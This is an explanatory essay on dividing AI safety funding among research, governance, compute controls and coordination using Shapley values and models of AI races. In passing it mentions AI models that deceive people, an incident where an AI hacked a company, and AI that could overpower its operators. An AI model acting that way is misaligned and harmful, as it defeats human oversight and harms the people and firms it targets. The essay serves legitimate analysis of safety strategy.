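# Allocating AI safety funding across complementary strategies with the Shapley value

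## What a safety funder needs to know

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Companies and governments fund some of this work, and private philanthropy funds much of the rest. Grants support activities as different as studying why models deceive people and drafting a bill. It is hard for a donor to work out what a particular grant achieved because these activities depend on each other. For example, a safety technique may go unused until a law requires it, but lawmakers can't usefully require a technique that nobody has invented. Economists and mathematicians have worked on problems like this for most of a century, largely in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the gains.

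### Four strategies

Safety work sorts, a little roughly, into four strategies: technical research (T), governance (G), compute controls (C) and coordination (K).

Technical research deals with the models themselves. *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, a job advertisement from the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, describes this work as testing models independently, attacking them to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), and working out how to interpret, align and control them. To align a model is to get it to pursue what its developers and users intend. The largest recent example is Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's biggest AI safety grant ever according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution's post, *Announcing our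 $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, splits the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its foundation's programme on AI's risks, has come to see alignment as one part of a larger problem. He writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team saw alignment as the main problem to solve for AI to go well. Many people in the field once thought that technical research would be more or less enough.

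Governance covers the laws, standards, audits and public bodies that set requirements for developers and check that they comply. Epoch AI supports this work by publishing data on how fast AI is advancing and what models can do. It doesn't draft laws, but regulators need measurements to set thresholds. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double what Epoch had received from them in the previous four.

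Governments can use compute controls because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few firms can make. They can count the chips, restrict their export or require them to carry certain features. The clearest dedicated funding dates back to 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees", listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These would be devices built into AI chips to let an outsider verify or limit what the owner does with them.

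Coordination means agreements among companies or countries, for instance to share safety findings or to slow down together, so that no developer has to cut corners to keep up with the others. A clean example is hard to find here too. The nearest is The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with money from government, philanthropy and industry. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the fund. The grant pays for alignment research, which falls under T, and only the joint funding by rival companies and governments falls under K.

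None of the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in its 2026 update went to chip controls or to agreements between developers. This imbalance may matter to a funder if those strategies make the others more valuable.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO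 on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. AI safety would therefore grow from about a third of its giving in 2025 to about half in 2026.

These are commitments, and some cover more than one year. Epoch's $68 million covers three years, and the "more than $70 million" for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, covers two. Grantees will therefore spend part of the 2026 billion in 2027 or later. Reported figures for the same grantee can also differ. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood is running on a $36 million grant, which could be one year of the larger sum or an earlier grant.

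The OpenAI Foundation is far richer on paper. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, so the total rises and falls with the company's valuation. The foundation began 2025 with some $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year, roughly 0.025% of what it held at the end. It has since sped up its giving, approving $1 billion in grant commitments and paying out hundreds of millions in the eight months to December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

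Counting that billion as safety money would be a mistake. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, spreads the planned billion over life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of models, and it was finalising a little over $130 million in grants when Zaremba described it. The safety share of that $130 million could be most of it or a small part, depending on whether biosecurity and cybersecurity count as safety.

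The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller, though familiar to safety organisations. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the expected total for 2025 at $34.92 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a separate tally of $34.33 million, with about $29 million going to AI. The fund estimated a total of between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2026 are more than thirty times what the fund gave to AI in 2025.

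AI shares have also made some donors rich, and may soon enrich others. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to list on the stock market, and Semafor cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Both figures are projections, and they cover all causes, not just AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much money will arrive, and when.

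Adding these figures together gives a total that mixes commitments with payments and safety funding with medical funding. They are still good enough to show that philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is above a billion dollars, and that most of it passes through one organisation. Stan also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies' shares. A fall in the market could shrink several safety budgets at once.

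### Three questions that donors run together

The next dollar should go to the strategy with the highest next-dollar value, meaning the rise in value from one more dollar at current spending. Past achievement has little bearing on this, because a strategy that has done very well may have no room for more money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its own work more than anything else, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Under those conditions, a dollar that helps recruit someone may do more than a dollar for a team that cannot fill its posts.

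*How much credit does each strategy deserve for a joint result?* Suppose that in 2030 all AI developers use some safety technique, a law requires it, and accidents are rare. Both the researchers and the lawyers contributed to that result. A funder may want to divide the credit between them to report to a board, or to decide whose judgement to trust next time. To do so, the funder has to estimate what would have happened in other circumstances, such as with the law but without the technique.

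*How should several payers split a bill?* Here the thing to divide is a cost. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. When other donors join, someone will have to decide how much each pays. Tallinn's fund already faces this problem. It publishes recommendations that go beyond what Tallinn himself will fund, so that other donors can fund the rest, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes matching pledges, which pay out when other people give. Donors can judge from an organisation's value whether it is worth the cost, but not how much each of them should pay.

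The answers can be completely different. Researchers and lawyers might deserve equal credit for a success even though every further dollar should go to the lawyers, and the donor who gains most from the arrangement might have funded neither group.

### A method and a rule

A small invented example can define the terms. Researchers have an alignment method that makes models safer but slower, and no developer will adopt it unless a rule forces competitors to do the same. Legislators could pass such a rule, but it would have nothing to require without the method. The method is T and the rule is G. A world with both is worth 100, and a world with neither is worth 0.

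A *coalition* is any set of strategies present together while the rest are absent. Two strategies make four coalitions: nothing, the method alone, the rule alone, and both. The *value function* v assigns each coalition S a number, v(S), the worth of the outcome when exactly the members of S are present. In this case

v(∅) = 0, v({T}) = 0, v({G}) = 0, v({T, G}) = 100.

The *marginal contribution* of a strategy is how much v rises when the strategy joins a given coalition. It depends heavily on the coalition, since the method adds 0 to an empty world and 100 to a world that already has the rule. The *counterfactual impact* of a strategy is its marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other strategies, which is the value of the world with the strategy minus the value of the world without it. For the method this is v({T, G}) − v({G}) = 100.

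Strategies are *complements* if their combined worth is more than the sum of their separate worths, and *substitutes* if it is less. The method and the rule are extreme complements, since each is worthless alone. Milder cases are easy to find in safety work. For example, *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* argues that careful technical analysis of how to enforce a compute rule makes the rule more feasible, and so more likely to pass.

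The world would lose 100 without the method and 100 without the rule, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. The researchers' donor and the lawyers' donor can each truthfully claim 100, for a total of 200 in claims on an achievement worth 100.

When the strategies are substitutes, the error is to give too little credit in total. Suppose instead that customers insist on safe models, so most developers adopt the method without being required to, and that the rule would keep the riskiest models off the market even without the method. The method alone is then worth 80 and the rule alone 70, but both together are still worth 100 because they prevent many of the same accidents. Removing the method would lose only 30, and removing the rule would lose only 20. The two claims total 50, so half of the achievement is credited to neither strategy.

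| Case | v({T}) | v({G}) | v({T, G}) | Impact of T | Impact of G | Sum of impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Independent | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| They overlap | 80 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

For two strategies the discrepancy has an exact size. With v(∅) = 0, the two counterfactual impacts sum to

v({T, G}) + [v({T, G}) − v({T}) − v({G})],

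and the bracket is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero when the strategies are independent. Larger groups are less tidy. Imagine three strategies of which any two do the whole job, so that each alone is worth 0 while every pair, and the full trio, is worth 100. The trio is worth more than the sum of its separate parts, yet removing any one member costs nothing and the counterfactual impacts sum to 0. To be sure that the impacts overshoot or exactly match the total, one needs a stronger condition: each strategy must add at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it.

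Counterfactual impact is still a useful number. If the rule is already in force, a donor who can supply the missing method for 60 (in the same units as the worth) should do it, because the full 100 is the right figure to compare with the cost. The number can mislead when several donors reason this way at the same time. If the method and the rule cost 60 each and neither has been funded, each donor counts on the other, sees an impact of 100 for 60, and goes ahead. Together they spend 120 on something worth 100. In the overlapping case, if each piece of work costs 40, each donor expects the other to pay, sees an impact of only 30 or 20, and drops out. Neither piece is funded, although either one alone would have repaid its cost.

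Cooperative game theory avoids the double counting with the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It gives each member its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the members could arrive, so the shares always add up to the total. Under this approach, the method and the rule get 50 each.

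## Which safety strategies reinforce or replace one another

The method and the rule in the earlier example were complements only because of the numbers invented for it. For real strategies, a funder needs a reason to expect that one will make another more or less valuable. Economists and political scientists have worked out several such reasons, mostly by modelling companies or countries that race to build a powerful technology and share the danger if it goes wrong. Four strategies form six pairs, and the strategies in a pair, such as research and law, can support each other in some circumstances and undercut each other in others.

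### Laws that bring safety methods into use

Competition between AI firms is a reason to pair technical research with governance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm shifts resources towards speed as more firms join the race. This pressure can keep firms from using a slow but safe method, like the one in the invented example, until a law binds them all. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies that call for regulation may simply want relief from the pressure to cut corners.

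*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose technology and a company that adapts it to a particular field. Weak rules can backfire, but if the regulator holds both companies to a suitable standard, each can count on the other to do its part, and both safety and performance end up higher than with no regulation. Research and governance are therefore complements when the rule is strict and covers all the relevant companies. This result is theoretical, but the reasoning is simple and doesn't depend on delicate assumptions, so a funder can rely on it more than on most of what follows.

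### Time for safety research

Laws, limits on chips and agreements can all slow AI development. The delay helps technical research if researchers learn something useful in the extra months. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out how much the delay might help.

Gan follows one AI lab from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its stock of compute doubles every six months. The danger is that people lose control of the AI for good, and at each moment its rate is

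λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S).

F is capability, from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is its growth rate. The term h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of each further increase in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Because S is in the exponent, new knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the lab's ordinary rate of learning, a month of safety work cuts later hazard by about 8 percent, and a year cuts it by about 64 percent.

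Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, AI advances on the same schedule and the lab learns more along the way. If it comes from capability research, the lab gains the same knowledge and also reaches each dangerous level of capability later, when it knows more. However, the lab also spends longer at each level with a risky model in use. In Gan's baseline, the extra time reduces cumulative hazard by 1.002 per unit of compute share, while the extra exposure adds 0.183. As a result, compute taken from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard than the same compute taken from customers.

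If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the comparison becomes 0.555 to 0.900, and the delay does net harm. The effect changes sign at about 16 percent of baseline productivity. This is a strong form of complementarity, because slowing a lab down raises the risk when safety researchers learn little and lowers it when they learn a lot. Gan notes an exception for an outright pause at the start. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so the lab later crosses the dangerous levels faster, which can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything.

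In the model's best-known results, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent and, under a more optimistic starting assumption, from 25 to 14 percent, without any delay to capability. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the lab spends the freed compute on safety as early as possible. The effect of delay appears when customers give up more. The table starts from the 75 percent case and gives the lowest risk that Gan found in each situation. The last two columns differ in whether customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends.

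| Services customers give up | Only customers fund safety | Research may also slow; customers can use the freed compute | Research may also slow; customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest sacrifice, the option to slow down adds less than one percentage point. With the largest it adds between 9 and 16.

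A funder should be careful about using these numbers. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 percent. He treated that regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. He says this choice makes safety research productive, so the finding that delay helps partly follows from it. The model also has only one lab, represents its rivals with a deadline, and assumes the danger ends when the period ends. When Gan lets the danger continue, one of his rules leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

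### Scarcer compute

A government could try to buy time by making compute expensive, but safety research needs compute too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when a higher price helps. Their developers split compute between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance, respectively, scale with compute, while θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). Having less compute therefore makes developers safer only when θ is greater than α/β. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, this threshold is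 θ = 1.

Successful technical research should make powerful systems easier to secure, which lowers θ. If it pushes θ below the threshold, a funder who supports both strategies would be funding a general limit on compute that does harm. On this account, technical research and compute controls are substitutes, whereas in Gan's model the delay that compute controls might bring makes research more valuable.

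Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find another reversal, which depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make each firm safer if there are fewer firms than a critical number, because each can put them into safety as well as speed, but make the race more dangerous if there are more. Nobody has shown whether today's few leading labs are above or below that number. The sign for this pair is uncertain, and it could differ between a tax on all compute and a control aimed at particular buyers.

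### Agreements that outsiders can check

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if all their competitors did the same. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. Each firm keeps going whatever the other does when the danger is low compared with the profits, but when the danger is high, each would rather stop as long as the other stops too.

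In the second situation, the outcome depends on how quickly the firms find out about each other. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at some finite point. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops alone falls behind before its rival reacts. Racing forever can then become self-enforcing, and if it does, disaster is certain eventually.

Compute controls can reveal violations of an agreement sooner. Gan cites earlier work showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, that chip monitoring can verify limits on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Compute controls and agreements are the clearest complements among the six pairs, because an agreement that nobody can check may be worth almost nothing.

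But more monitoring isn't always better. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped. An improvement in monitoring can then break an agreement that a further improvement would restore. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. Funding half of a verification system may therefore yield much less than half its value.

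Laws depend on the same visibility. Suppose a law requires labs to devote a fifth of their compute to safety. An inspector can count the chips, but safety research and capability research look much alike from outside. According to Gan, even Anthropic's own estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Compute controls therefore support a law that caps total compute much better than one that governs how labs use it.

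Governance and coordination overlap more, because a national law that binds every lab does much of what an agreement among them would do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If one lab holds back alone, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that one firm's credible commitment would slow the others, but they are more hopeful about what that could achieve.

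Within one country, voluntary safety pledges and laws that limit the speed of AI development are mostly substitutes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan expects it not to slow the race. Such a pledge would add little to a law that did limit speed. Between countries, the two strategies are more likely to be complements, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China, and a government can promise other countries only what it can enforce domestically.

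Coordination also affects technical research directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to solve alignment, draw resources away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries and finds that an agreement cutting capability research to 2.5 percent of compute leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. An agreement that allows 5 percent for capability research but devotes 25 percent to safety leaves a 41 percent chance, because the extra safety research more than offsets the faster capability research.

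The same two strategies can also look like substitutes. In Gan's racing model, making every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk by 21.4 percentage points, from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. When the labs coordinate their speed, only a few points of risk remain for safety spending to remove.

Part of this comes from the choice of scale. If the risk starts at 40 percent and two measures each halve the remaining risk, either one alone removes 20 percentage points, but together they remove only 30, so in percentage points they are substitutes. Measured by the proportion of the remaining risk that each removes, they don't interact. A funder has to pick a scale before asking whether two strategies are complements.

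### Safety work that replaces other safety work

AI companies pay for some safety work themselves because unreliable products drive customers away. Suppose a company would spend 50 to reach the level of reliability it wants. A donor then gives an outside team 10 for the same kind of work, and the team publishes its results. If the company cuts its own spending to 40, its models are no safer than before, and it has 10 more to spend on making them powerful. If it keeps cutting its spending to match outside funding, that funding makes the models safer only once it exceeds 50.

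Governments and the public could respond in a similar way. Visible failures make people aware of the risk, which leads to stricter rules and bigger safety budgets. Failures then become rarer until concern fades. Safety work that prevents visible failures would therefore also weaken the pressure for regulation. Both effects probably grew stronger after the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company, because it gave businesses a commercial reason to spend more on safety and politicians a reason to listen.

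Together, these two equilibria would lead a funder away from research that a lab might produce anyway within a few months, and towards political advocacy, ways of verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research with no early commercial use.

The commercial half of the argument is persuasive for work close to a company's products, but it assumes that the company has a fixed safety target. If outside research makes safety cheaper, the company may buy more of it, just as people with cheaper heating often keep their homes warmer. In Gan's compute model, one month of ordinary safety learning removes about 8 percent of the later hazard, so a team that delivers a result a year before a lab would have is still valuable. Even complete displacement only lowers the value of technical research in every coalition, without making it a substitute for any of the other three strategies.

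The political half of the argument does concern two strategies, technical research and governance. But some technical work produces warnings instead of removing them, because independent testers and red teams look for failures and report them. Safety knowledge also accumulates, so if researchers hold back to let early failures alarm legislators, they will know less later, when a failure may be too large to recover from. The argument stops applying at that stage, because if an AI can overpower the people who run it, they won't get a warning they can act on. Nobody knows when that stage begins. Alarm can also lead to bad law, such as weak regulation that backfires. One reply is that advocates with a plan ready can turn alarm into good law, but that is a reason to fund more advocacy rather than less research.

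This effect makes research and governance substitutes if advocates can pass a law only after an accident, because research that prevents accidents then reduces what advocacy can achieve. If they can pass the law without an accident, the research doesn't hinder them, and the law still helps by bringing safety methods into use. The argument includes no estimate of how often accidents lead to legislation or how good that legislation is, which are questions for historians of regulation. It justifies a modest discount on research that mainly fixes visible faults, and no discount on other research.

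### Safer technology and bolder developers

AI systems could be as dangerous as ever a few years after researchers find a cheap way to align most of them and tell every company about it. The reason would be risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. The breakthrough would make a system of any given power less dangerous, but companies would use some or all of that gain to build more powerful systems and beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this scenario to introduce an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance, which Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) also present in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

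Developers may trade the gain from a safety advance for performance when they still have room to do so. If they are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, the whole gain goes to safety. Small advances therefore help most when developers are reckless, and only large advances are sure to help when developers are more careful. This kind of risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Modeling Cooperation warns that competition between AI companies can cancel all the benefit of a safety advance, but considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice.

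Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a safety advance can make disaster more likely. They model two rival states that can wait, deploy a weaker but well-understood version of a technology, or deploy the strongest version they can build. In one example, the rivalry is mild and one state is ahead. Both states always deploy the strongest version if it carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster per attempt. Just above 17 percent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above about 20 percent the leader can wait too. A small safety advance that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. In the model, safer technology is certain to reduce the total risk only if both states would already deploy their strongest version at every stage. Bitter rivals are more likely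 to be in that position, so a greater willingness to deploy is more likely to offset a safety gain when the states are on fairly good terms.

The stopping rule in Fudenberg and Koh allows a rough estimate of how large the offset could be. Firms keep developing as long as the proportional growth in their profits exceeds the hazard rate λ, so they stop later when the hazard is lower. Consider an invented example that fits the paper's assumptions, in which λ is constant and each firm's profits are proportional to 1 + t after developing for a time t. Profits then grow at the rate 1/(1 + t), so the firms stop at t = 1/λ − 1, when the accumulated hazard is λt = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, they stop at t = 1, and the chance of disaster is 39 percent. If safety research halves λ to 0.25, they continue until t = 3, and the chance rises to 53 percent.

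The answer changes if the rewards of further development fade faster. Suppose profit growth falls as e^(−t), so the firms stop at t = ln(1/λ). Halving λ from 0.10 to 0.05 then lowers the chance of disaster from 21 to 14 percent. It would have fallen to 11 percent if the firms had stopped at the same point as before, so their extra development cancels about a third of the benefit. Technical research on its own is therefore least valuable where further progress stays very profitable.

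All these models assume that developers respond to the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether people in a simplified race between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the competition. As its title states, falling behind drives unsafe choices. If real developers also care more about their position than about the danger, safer technology will lead them to take less extra risk than the models predict. The experiment provides some evidence about behaviour, though volunteers in a game are a weak guide to company boards.

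The condition for the offset also suggests that a compute cap or a legal limit on performance could prevent it, because developers couldn't respond to a safety advance by increasing power beyond the limit. This is a second reason to treat technical research as a complement to governance and compute controls, and it applies even when developers would adopt the new method without a law requiring it.

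### Judgments in place of measurements

None of these papers measures how much a dollar for one strategy changed the return on another. They show what follows from assumptions about profits, rivalry and danger, and the experiment covers only one of the steps involved. Measurement would be hard because we can observe only one world, the strategies are all partly in place, and the catastrophe that matters most hasn't happened. Gan says that testing even his own predictions would require records of research compute, how much capacity customers use, progress in capability, and how fast particular safety work reduces assessed danger. Labs don't yet keep all of these records.

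Smaller questions are easier to answer. Researchers could compare how quickly developers adopt the same safety technique where a law requires it and where none does, or check whether labs cut their own spending on a problem after a large outside grant. Until someone does this, any figure a funder assigns to a combination of strategies is a structured judgment. The funder should state the mechanism behind the figure and the condition that would reverse its sign, such as how productive safety research is or whether developers can still trade safety for speed.

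## Estimating what each combination is worth

Before anyone can estimate v, a funder has to decide what the players are, which outcome counts, what the world looks like when a strategy is absent, and whether to include other people's reactions. These decisions matter more than the arithmetic that follows. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) uses the Shapley value to study how the parts of a prompt influence a language model. It points out that once the players, the reference point and the scale are fixed, only one Shapley division is possible.

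### Choosing the players

A player should be something the funder can imagine removing while everything else continues. Whole strategies meet this test fairly well. Single grants meet it too, but a large funder makes hundreds of them, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. The empty coalition is worth 0 by definition, so the funder has to estimate 15 values for four players and 1,023 for ten.

Most funders will therefore have to group their grants. *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model* (Mukerji, Ravi et al., 2024) does this for a set of Amazon shopping aids that recommend products and answer customers' questions. Its model tracks about 2,000 kinds of customer behaviour, but the paper sorts the aids into three channels and a handful of features before valuing them.

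The grouping of strategies into players should follow the decisions the funder has to make. It should also be fixed before anyone sees results, because splitting one player into two can change every share even if nothing else has changed. In the running example, the players are technical research (T), governance (G), compute controls (C) and coordination (K). AI developers, governments and other donors count as part of the world in which the strategies operate.

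### Choosing the outcome

The funder needs to use the same event and deadline for every coalition, because estimates of the chance of "catastrophe" vary enormously with the definition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts who rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities gave a 21.5 percent chance that these would cause such an outcome within five years. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. The two groups of forecasters also differed, but a funder who used one source for some coalitions and the other source for the rest would still get meaningless results.

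A broad definition of the event can also obscure a strategy's effect. For example, it might include a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, which an agreement to slow down the training of new models might do little to prevent. In the running example, the event is a disaster within ten years that kills at least a million people or leaves humanity permanently unable to control its AI systems. The value v(S) is the number of percentage points by which coalition S lowers the chance of that event.

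### Deciding what "absent" means

A strategy's absence could mean that nobody spends anything on it, or that spending stays at today's level without the new grant. Health economists face the same choice. *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a World Health Organization programme compares treatments with a "null", a hypothetical state in which nobody delivers any treatment for the disease. The common alternative is to compare a new treatment with current practice, which implicitly assumes that current practice is efficient.

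Nobody can observe the null, so the programme calculates it. Let λ_C be the current rate of the disease, c the share of people a treatment reaches, and e the proportion by which it cuts their rate. Without the treatment, the rate would be

λ_N = λ_C / (1 − c · e).

Suppose half of all AI development uses a safety technique that cuts the hazard from that half by 20 percent. If the overall hazard is now 3.6 percent a year, it would be 3.6 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 4.0 percent without the technique.

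This estimate is much less reliable for AI than for a well-studied disease, since both c and e are guesses. The absence of a strategy could also have changed more than the hazard. Safety researchers helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, which then helped make chatbots a commercial success. Without their work, AI might have been less safe but also developed more slowly.

Using today as the baseline avoids that problem, but v then measures only what new money adds. This works for deciding on new grants, but the no-spending baseline is better suited to dividing credit among whole strategies. A funder who starts from today also has to state the size of each grant, because an extra $10 million for research and an extra $1 billion count as different players in the Shapley calculation.

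Researchers who use Shapley values to explain machine-learning outputs face the same difficulty. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the results and that a neutral one may not exist. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), different ways of representing absence are not interchangeable. The running example uses the no-spending baseline, and each strategy is either absent or present as a well-funded programme of fixed size.

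### Deciding whether reactions count

Most models of AI risk are static and leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this among the field's unsolved problems. Modellers can include these responses, which means guessing many more parameters, or keep the model simple and redo it often.

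Estimates of v should include developers' reactions, because v is meant to describe what would really happen and leaving reactions out can hide an interaction. Suppose technical research would remove 9 points of risk if developers behaved as before, but they use a third of that gain to build more powerful systems, so research alone removes 6. A law that limits performance removes 2 points on its own and also prevents this reaction, and the two together remove 12. The pair then removes 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects. An estimate that ignored reactions would credit research alone with 9 points and find an interaction of only 1.

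Other donors' reactions are harder to handle. If a large funder would support any technical team that a small donor dropped, the small donor's grant changes little, however good the team is. That matters when the small donor decides where to give. Someone dividing credit among strategies should ignore the large funder's reaction, because otherwise a combination meant to exclude technical work would still include it.

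### Asking experts

There are no data for most of the 15 coalitions, so a funder will mostly have to ask people. The closest existing estimate comes from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave the chance of catastrophe under business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". With the mitigations, the chance was about 10 percentage points lower both for dangerous capabilities (12 percent) and for competition between developers (7 percent). At best, this gives the worth of one coalition. It isn't clear which one, because the survey deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence and the experts may have imagined different policies.

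A funder's question should be more specific: "Suppose technical research and governance each have a programme of this size, and nobody works on compute controls or coordination. What is the chance of this event within ten years?" Asking for the remaining risk, then subtracting it from the original risk, prevents anyone from accidentally estimating a reduction larger than the original risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) that would suit this task. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organisers then combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The same people answer every question,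 and skilled forecasters probe their reasoning.

The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, 3 of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has plenty of past incidents to check estimates against. There is far less history for checking guesses about AI treaties.

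One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates from two benchmarks that test similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. That may be good enough for a rough estimate of risk, but four of the six interactions in the running example are smaller than 3.6 points. Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper worry that AI systems would be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

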